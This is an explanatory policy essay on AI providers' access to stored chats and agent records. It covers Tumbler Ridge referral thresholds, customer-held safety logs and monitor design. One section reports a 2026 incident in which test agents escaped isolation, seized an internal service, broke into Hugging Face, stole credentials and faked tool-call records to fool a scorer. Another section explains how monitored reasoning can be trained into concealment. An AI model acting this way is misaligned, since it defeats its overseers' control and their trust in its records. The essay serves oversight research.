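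Neither company's announcement offers customers attestation, and neither OpenAI's guide to its data controls nor Anthropic's documentation on data retention mentions it. The Next Web noted that the technical detail was not public when OpenAI previewed its system. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper, which its documentation cites for the terms of Private Retention.

### When only the customer can read the evidence

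The insurer benefits from having its own staff investigate, because they know whether the company has hired a security tester this month, which engineer was on holiday and which server normally uses the stolen key. An Anthropic reviewer reading the same 20 requests would know none of this. If a hired tester sent the requests, the insurer could find out with one phone call.

People still have to handle the alerts that the software raises. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that security chiefs at regulated firms must now staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank already has a team for this. A small medical software company may have only one engineer, who also has other duties, and an alert that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday. Gogia describes the same shift of work and adds that Private Safety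 Processing does not give a company a forensic record of what happened.

An alert may give the customer little information. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that checks whether agents are following their users' instructions. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists what its alerts contain: the time, the model, the request and response IDs, whether OpenAI registered a block, and one of four categories (unintended data transfer, unintended data access, destructive activity or "other"). Most customers also get a short description based on the category, but that field is empty for ZDR requests. OpenAI's documentation does not connect these alerts with Private Safety Processing, whose customers are supposed to receive fuller ones. An ordinary ZDR customer that received an alert marked "other" would have to use the request ID to find the request in its own logs, if it kept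 any.

OpenAI warns that this monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The monitor also runs after the agent acts, so the agent may have deleted files before the alert arrives. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

The provider loses evidence that could improve its safeguards. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the customer-held data to train its models or classifiers. If the software repeatedly mistakes a pharmacist's routine questions for weapons research, Anthropic's engineers may never see the text that caused the errors unless the customer volunteers it. Anthropic would also find it harder to write detailed public warnings. Pogorelec mentions a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an agent attacked roughly 50 organizations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials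 between sessions. Other companies can use such details to defend themselves, but only if someone has been able to study the attack.

The system is much less effective when the customer is the attacker. Suppose criminals set up a front company, qualify for the service and send the 20 requests themselves. Anthropic's software would send its Safety Case to the criminals, showing them which of their methods attracted attention. OpenAI would at least receive a category and severity and could close the account. If the criminals appealed, however, they could choose which text to share and edit it first. A hash of each record, kept in OpenAI's index, would reveal edits but not missing context, unless OpenAI also insisted on seeing every related record.

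The criminals would also control the storage, so they could delete the records or withdraw the key as soon as an alert arrived. The provider could refuse to serve a customer whose records its software can no longer read, but by then the evidence might be gone. A suspect cannot destroy evidence this way in the 30-day store that Anthropic runs.

Both companies reduce this risk by choosing which customers are eligible. A known bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals, and Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 large customers while designing the system. OpenAI can also use Safety Retention to regain access to flagged content, which is a sensible last resort when a customer's staff or users are causing trouble. It works poorly for investigating the customer itself, because OpenAI gives written notice first and a guilty customer would simply leave.

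A company that sells a chatbot to the public is a harder case than the bank or the front company. It is usually honest, but it knows little about its users and earns money from them. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. Under these systems, such a company would also judge the evidence against its users, and no one at OpenAI or Anthropic could check whether it had looked at that evidence.

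### One attacker behind several customers

Suppose the thief has stolen keys from four companies and sends five of the 20 requests through each. Each account's odds then reach only 32 in a million, which is too low for the software to alert any of the four. Anyone who knew that one person had sent all 20 would put the odds at about even, but each company can open only the five sent through its own key. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's threat report did much the same with software that rotated stolen keys.

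Someone therefore has to link the accounts. Internet addresses and request timing can sometimes be enough to do this without the text, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even for ordinary ZDR customers, so it could add up scores across accounts it had already linked. Linking accounts by the content of their requests is harder, because the software would have to compare the text, or fingerprints derived from it, across companies that chose these systems to keep their data apart. A fingerprint detailed enough to match two requests about the same target could also reveal that two rival companies were working on the same deal.

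OpenAI says it built Private Safety Processing partly to address the risk of coordination across accounts, but its announcement does not explain how the system would combine records from different customers. Anthropic's announcement does not explain this either, although the need to compare accounts was central to its case for retention. Where Amazon and Google operate the safeguards themselves, a thief with one key on each cloud could go unnoticed unless the two companies shared information.

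Anthropic had earlier built Clio, which it described in December 2024, to find patterns across many accounts without having people read the chats. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model writes a description of each group, and the system drops any group that contains too few users. Analysts see the descriptions of the remaining groups. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used prompts with a similar structure.

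In February 2025 Anthropic used Clio for the first report of its Economic Index, a study of the kinds of work people do with Claude. That month it also described a related method for monitoring agents that operate computers, in which a model summarizes individual sessions and then summarizes those summaries for human reviewers. Later in 2025 Google researchers published Urania, which analyses chats in a similar way but adds differential privacy, a technique that uses random noise to mathematically limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. Clio has no such guarantee and depends on the model leaving out private details and on the minimum group size.

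Clio could find the spammers because Anthropic held all of their conversations. It could not compare the thief's four sets of requests if each were in a different company's storage under a different key. Even if all the requests were in one place, the rule that protects people in small groups could hide a lone attacker who used only four accounts.

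## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision to tell the police

Jesse Van Rootselaar was a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. She used a personal ChatGPT account, so OpenAI stored her chats and its staff could read them. In June 2025, when she was 17, OpenAI's software flagged the account. Employees read the text and the company banned her, but it did not tell the police.

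On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

### The debate in June 2025 and the response in 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported what had happened inside OpenAI. According to Israel National News's summary of that report, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Standard, citing the same report, says about a dozen employees debated whether to act. Some thought the chats pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it.

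In a lawsuit filed in California on 21 September 2026, British Columbia alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s coverage, the claim rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*. No court has ruled on the claim.

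In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, dated 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a police referral, and had not found "credible and imminent planning". This is compatible with the *Journal*'s version, since staff can recommend a referral and leaders can still conclude that the case falls short of the rule.

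After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with information about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, 1News (2026) reported. The company found a second account after the police released her name. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's safety team on 24 February. Solomon said afterwards that "of course a failure" had occurred (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). The justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). In the letter two days later, OpenAI promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses. It also said that under its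 newer criteria it would refer the June 2025 account to the police.

Altman later told the community he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not reported the account, in a letter quoted in OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). That same week, *Mother Jones* published an account of the alleged conversations without describing its sources. Sharma called the details shocking, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). She then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press'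 *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### From a classifier to a police officer

Tiered review starts with deciding what the software should look for. Early in ChatGPT's history, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By June 2025, OpenAI was also looking for violence. OpenAI says its abuse detection flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities" (quoted in The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*).

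OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) says trained reviewers then look at the exchange the software flagged, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. A software flag appears to be enough for a reviewer to open the text.

The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI bans people for breaking its rules, including by writing things that no police force would act on, but it refers people to the police because of what they might do next.

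| Step | Test in June 2025 | Test in the April 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the account | Signs of furthering violent activities | Signs of a policy violation or harmful activity |
| Trained reviewer reads it | Did the user break the usage policy, and does the account warrant referral? | Did the user break the rules, might they carry out violence, or does the case need a closer look? |
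| Closer investigation | No published test; staff debated and leaders decided | Signs of potentially serious real-world harm, judged by structured criteria |
| Account ban | A violation of the usage policy | A violation serious enough for a ban; OpenAI also looks for the user's other accounts |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not discussed a target, means or timing |

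OpenAI does not publish the scores at which its software raises a flag, and its April post does not name the person who makes the final decision on a referral. Banned users can appeal, but the post mentions no way for users to learn that OpenAI has reported them to the police or to contest the report.

The referral rule had become firmer as well as broader. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, said the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Under the April version, OpenAI notifies the police when it finds such a risk, and the rule no longer includes the words "serious physical".

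OpenAI's rule for telling the police still includes the word "imminent", which is odd because the company says it would now report an account that it banned about eight months before the attack. Either the chats suggested that violence was much closer than it turned out to be, or OpenAI now applies the word to a danger that might be most of a year away. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about which cases the rule covers.

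### Reading a million innocent people's chats

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. Suppose also that its classifier catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are assumed because OpenAI publishes no error rates for its system.

The classifier flags 900 planners and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, or about one million people, so about one flagged person in 1,100 is a planner.

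Human reviewers now read the flagged chats. Suppose they correctly keep 90% of the planners and wrongly keep 1% of the innocent people:

- planners: 900 × 0.9 = 810
- innocent people: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

The reviewers have raised the odds that a case involves a planner from one in 1,100 to about one in 13. They have read the chats of a million innocent people to do so, more than 1,200 for every planner they identified, and have mistakenly dismissed 90 planners. At five minutes a case, the work would occupy about 46 full-time reviewers for a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages, and a former reviewer who felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

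If the company referred everyone who remained, it would report about 12 innocent people to the police for each planner. A third stage with the same accuracy would cut the list to 729 planners and 100 innocent people, but it probably wouldn't be as accurate, because the 10,000 innocent people still on the list are those whose chats look most like a planner's. An expert who reads the same words as the first reviewer may well make the same mistake. To do much better, the expert would need other evidence, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone directly, and usually only the police or the family can find that out.

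Suppose OpenAI lowered the threshold, and its reviewers now flagged 95% of the planners and 3% of the innocent people. The list would then contain 855 planners and 30,000 innocent people. That is 45 more planners and 20,000 more innocent people than before, or about 440 more innocent people for each additional planner. Someone thinking about preventing a school shooting may accept that trade-off, but it would be harder to accept if each of the 20,000 had to expect armed officers at the door.

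OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate it would make about 800 a year, far fewer than the 10,810 in the example, so its process is probably stricter than the example assumes. The total does not show how many of the referrals were right. OpenAI has not said how many led to arrests or charges, or how the figure compares with earlier quarters.

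OpenAI now seems to volunteer users' chats to the police more often than governments request them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, not counting 28 emergency requests. The comparison is rough, because the two counts cover different periods and one request may cover several accounts. OpenAI can refer a user to the police on its own decision, without the legal process that a government normally needs to obtain content.

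### The argument that OpenAI's rule failed

The victims' families and the province have together filed more than thirty lawsuits, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by warning the police. What happened in June 2025 supports a large part of their case. The software flagged the account. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to ministers from two McGill University researchers, reports that it did so more than once. People read the chats, and some saw the danger. The failure came at the last step, when the company decided how to respond.

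OpenAI's February letter is unusually strong evidence for this, because the company concedes that its newer criteria would have led it to refer the same account to the police. But OpenAI wrote the letter while the shooting was in the news and angry ministers were waiting for an answer, so it could hardly have said anything else. A reviewer who did not know about the shooting might have found the case less clear.

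The families' lawyers sometimes claim too much. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page the law firm uses to seek victims' relatives as clients, says that OpenAI potentially knew about the shooting before it happened. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack. They say he and Van Rootselaar began discussing preparations for it in November 2025, five months after the ban. Those messages were on Discord, a different service. By the time of the ban, OpenAI had seen someone preoccupied with gun violence, but a plan for this shooting may not have existed yet.

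A report would also have reached officers who already knew her. They had answered several mental health calls about her, most recently in spring 2025, and had once seized guns from the home. The guns were later returned to their lawful owner, about a month before the shooting according to a relative. Knowing about the chats might have led police to visit again, or changed the decision to return the guns. It is uncertain whether this would have stopped her, particularly since police and a later court filing give conflicting accounts of whether one of the guns used at the school had been among those seized.

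Other critics object to OpenAI making the decision at all. David Eby, the province's premier, called it unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report such concerns. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues that Parliament is at fault for never setting a legal duty to report. She compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and with health professionals, who have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. She writes that companies will tend not to act if they face no consequences for getting it wrong.

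That was a fair description of the incentives in June 2025, but they have since shifted. A missed attack can now bring dozens of lawsuits, while a needless report does almost no harm to the company and a great deal to the user. A legal duty that punished only missed cases would push companies further toward reporting too much. The comparison with health professionals is weaker too, because a psychiatrist has usually met the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone, while OpenAI's reviewer has only a transcript.

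### The people a lower threshold would expose

The civil liberties objection starts with the million innocent people in the worked example, who each lose some privacy when a reviewer opens their chats. Those the company reports to the police may also face questioning, a search or arrest over words they never meant for another person. Even Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, a scathing response to OpenAI's April post, accepts that reporting users to the police raises "very real privacy concerns". OpenAI says civil liberties experts advise it, alongside psychiatrists and police specialists, but it has not published their advice.

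Reporting a user to the authorities can harm that person, as a case in Brazil shows. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

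The missing replies could matter a great deal, because a violent sentence reads differently if the chatbot had just asked for the next scene of a thriller, or had spent an hour encouraging the user's anger. If reviewers see the whole conversation but the police get only the user's messages, the police have worse evidence than the company that reported the user. The company could send the replies too and leave out unrelated chats.

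Officers in Florida also received only one side of a conversation, but they had other evidence. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* report, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Officers visited the woman to check that she was safe. She had saved screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation. The referral led the police to a person in danger who could confirm the threat. Many reports will not name a victim, so officers will have little to check except the user.

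Distress and intent can look alike in writing, which is the difficulty for mental health professionals. A new mother frightened by unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby may describe them in detail because they horrify her. Such thoughts are common and are not a sign that she wants to act on them, but a classifier may detect only a parent, a baby and an act of violence. A police visit could make her condition worse and lead her to stop telling anyone, including a doctor.

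OpenAI accepted part of this argument in August 2025, when it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private, and it directs suicidal users to crisis lines instead. For linked teenage accounts, it may alert a parent to signs of serious self-harm, and in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) it promises to share only what the parent or emergency responders need. But someone can be both suicidal and dangerous to others, as Van Rootselaar reportedly was, and the policy on self-harm then conflicts with the policy on threats to others. Warning a parent is not always safe either, since Van Rootselaar's mother was among the first people she killed.

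Mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI judge difficult cases. They should be better than a general reviewer at recognizing the frightened mother, so they could reduce false reports as well as missed ones. But they will still be using text to judge someone they have never met.

### What a separate access rule could have changed

Requiring an access warrant would probably have made no difference in June 2025. An independent approver would have let a reviewer read a run of violent chats flagged by software, the same employees would have had the same debate, and the same leaders could have decided against a referral. Tighter access rules would mainly have protected the million innocent people, for instance by letting a reviewer see only the flagged exchange at first and requiring approval to open the rest.

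Storing conversations allowed OpenAI to make an informed decision about whether to tell the police, though the decision it made was not a good one. Without stored conversations, software could still have flagged individual messages as they were sent, and the company could still have banned the account. But employees could not have reviewed several days of conversation, and the RCMP would have had less to examine after the shooting.

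Because OpenAI had stored the text, it also had a chance to correct its decision. O'Leary wrote that the company began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before February. If the looser test was in use before the shooting, staff could have applied it to accounts they had already banned. In March, Solomon asked for a similar review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In the worked example, that would mean rereading a million innocent people's chats. A search limited to bans related to violence on which reviewers had disagreed would be far smaller, and would have included Van Rootselaar.

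The change most likely to have mattered is having someone outside OpenAI's management decide whether to tell the police. Giansante reports that Solomon and Altman discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and make that decision. Employees who lost the argument inside the company could then have taken it to those experts. Canadian banks already send suspicious transaction reports to an intermediary, the federal agency FINTRAC, which passes information to the police only when it meets a legal test. A similar panel for chats would add another group of readers, so it should see only the few cases that OpenAI's own investigators had found serious or could not agree on.

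Such a panel would also need a record of why OpenAI had declined to refer someone. An ordinary audit trail would show which employees opened Van Rootselaar's chats, but not what they recommended or who overruled them, questions that are now before the courts. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or the number of bans. If it published those figures and the number of referrals that police found baseless, outsiders could begin to replace the assumed 810 and 10,000 with real data.

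## The July 2026 agent break-in and the reading of agent records

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was much freer to read these agents' records than the ChatGPT conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case, because it owned the models and was running the test, and no user had confided anything to the agents. Even so, OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were involved until a week after the break-in ended.

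### Warnings before the break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service in May. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar activity in a run of the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI shut the service down and preserved its storage, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

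Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the two only after a further alert on 19 July and another day's investigation.

OpenAI already had the agents' reasoning, so storing more would not have helped. The company says its current software for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July, it was using such monitoring mainly on internal coding agents, not on research runs. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. People had also seen earlier evidence and decided that the test could continue, so they might have dismissed another alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert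 is false.

OpenAI later reviewed the stored chains of thought from one training run that had helped produce the main model in the break-in. The rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI could not have measured this in July if it had discarded the reasoning during training.

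### What three visits to OpenAI established

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how their account changed as OpenAI gave them more records.

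| Visit | Records | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; the full set of 1.2 million message-board entries arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with about 30% of the relevant agent activity | Approximate times, the main types of message, and how agents reasoned about ethics |
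| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity | Who wrote and read which messages, the order of events, and that agents had falsified some records |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The Decoder had relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal the test solutions. From the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their own task was impossible. Hugging Face's server logs would probably have looked much the same under either motive. A chain of thought can mislead, but the messages the agents sent one another supported the same explanation.

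OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, a poor way to find other kinds of behavior. It chose most of the final set with a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the message board. The investigators then checked the set for gaps by taking 100 random messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. An outside reader who receives complete, unredacted transcripts can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company chooses which ones to hand over.

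Software did almost all of the reading, so a rule that restricts only human readers would have covered very little of this investigation. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript and nearly a century of full-time work for all 1,300. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to search the records and checked selected passages themselves. They caught these models making errors and could not rule out deliberate deception, particularly because one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models involved in the break-in.

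### Agents that falsified their own records

The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and many therefore tried to change what it would find. At least 20% of the agents in the final set showed a clear interest in tampering. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differed from the real one. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

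Engineers usually build a tamper-evident log to catch a dishonest employee or an intruder. An agent's log also has to resist tampering by the agent itself. Some agents edited log files inside their own environment, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. The tool results were easier to fake because they passed through software that the agents had learned to control. A second record of each command, made outside the agent's reach, would let an investigator check the first.

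The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" They often described their fakes in the chain of thought while planning and testing them, so the reasoning in these transcripts was sometimes better evidence than the record of the agents' actions.

### Test runs and customer runs

Requiring OpenAI's safety staff to get an access warrant before reading these test runs would have made little sense. The agents were working on a published set of test tasks, OpenAI reports no effect on customer data, and any delay would have given the agents more time.

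Customers' trajectories are different. If an insurance company asks an agent to fix its billing software, the trajectory may contain the company's source code, a database password, and claimants' names and diagnoses. The claimants did not choose to use the agent, and an engineer at the AI company would rarely need to see any of this. Software can monitor such an agent while it works, as it already does for some business customers, without opening the record to staff.

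The July records show how a test that starts without any private data can still collect a lot of it. OpenAI reports that one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and shared them with other agents. Agents later downloaded four private code repositories and retrieved rows from private datasets. Records of worse behavior are likely to contain more of other people's information, and people will also want to read those records more.

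A single access rule would therefore make test runs too slow to review or customer runs too easy to open. It would be better to base access on where a record came from, and tighten it if the contents required. Safety staff and outside assessors could open internal test runs by default, after software had hidden passwords, keys and data taken from outsiders. Customer runs would stay closed until a flag and an access warrant justified opening them. The software could replace a credential with the same label wherever it appeared, so investigators could still follow it from one agent to the next. Because the software would make mistakes, the originals would have to remain available with approval.

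### Outside readers and what they may publish

Some outsiders could see agents' reasoning before the break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

On 16 November OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and set out protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Having assessors work on the company's premises can make wider access safer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a company can supervise assessors there and limit what they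 take away.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff may read many transcripts from past training and test runs, as well as raw reasoning from a few models. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They take disputes to their contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which they can also approach directly. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

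Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

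The right to read a record is separate from the right to publish its contents, and companies have granted the right to read more freely.

| Assessment | What the assessors could read | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and the message board | OpenAI could remove any non-public information; the report states whether important material is missing |
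| METR at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data and a private version of the August risk report | Anthropic could remove any non-public information; METR could say that it had, and whether its findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
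| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and many past transcripts | No results about internal-only models; OpenAI may also request removal of other non-public information |

The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal-only research model. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the board committee, which receives its unredacted findings, but not the public. METR and Redwood published a long account of that kind of model in August, so the newer terms are stricter on this point.

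METR's work at Anthropic shows how much of what reviewers read can be left out of what they publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there for eleven weeks. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic's worry about trade secrets is legitimate, but outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

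Private access was still useful. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make that criticism because it had read the private version, and Anthropic did not remove the figures, so the public could learn of them.

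A clause that covers all "non-public information" applies equally to a patient's diagnosis and an embarrassing test result. Removing the diagnosis protects the patient, and the reader loses nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower right to remove sensitive material. The assessor would keep editorial control and say whether the gaps affect the conclusions. But if the company still decides what counts as sensitive, someone independent needs to settle any disagreement with the assessor.

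*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that staff ignored an alert, which no software update can fix. Findings of this sort are also restricted because Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

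### Reading reasoning without training on it

Purpose limitation usually protects the person whose data a company holds. It also matters for chains of thought, even those that contain no personal data, because a developer that trains a model on what its monitors find can teach the model to hide its reasoning.

Researchers at OpenAI demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). They had one model monitor another that was learning to program and sometimes cheated on its tests. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized the programming model whenever the monitor found cheating in its chain of thought. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but had stopped writing about it,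 so the monitor could no longer catch it.

Keeping a model's reasoning out of the training signal may not stop training from distorting it. Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that penalties based only on a model's final output can also make its reasoning look more innocent. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning also tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, so training that rewards the answers also rewards the reasoning.

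People can create the same pressure without training a model on the monitor's findings, by using those findings to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a training run and keeps one in which the monitor finds no cheating. If two versions have stopped cheating and two have only stopped mentioning it, all four look equally good, and the developer has an even chance of choosing a model that hides its cheating.

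After the break-in, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought wherever a model is connected to tools. It also plans to use more reward models, which score behaviour during training, to discourage misconduct. This training could make the monitoring less effective if the reward models read the reasoning, or if engineers adjust them until the monitor stops flagging problems.

A complete ban on learning from the reasoning would go too far, because monitoring it would then have little point. Developers can often correct the circumstances that led to a thought instead of penalizing the thought. In July, for example, the reasoning showed agents looking for ways to cheat because they had impossible tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the permitted way. OpenAI could remove those tasks without training any model to hide its reasoning.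 The access rule could reflect this difference by letting security staff and test designers read flagged reasoning, while requiring the people who set training rewards to get separate approval and record what they used it for. Some reasoning should also stay out of every training decision, so that the developer can later check whether its models behave better or only reveal less in their reasoning.

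### Logs of what staff and leaders ask for

Systems that record an agent's work also record the person who gave it the task. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, partly because the group would need fewer people to cooperate. Leaders planning something illegal have usually needed employees, officials or soldiers, any of whom might refuse or tell others. If AI agents did the work, the records of their work might be the only evidence. The paper's remedies include rules for insiders' use of powerful systems, and monitoring and oversight that do not depend on the people in charge.

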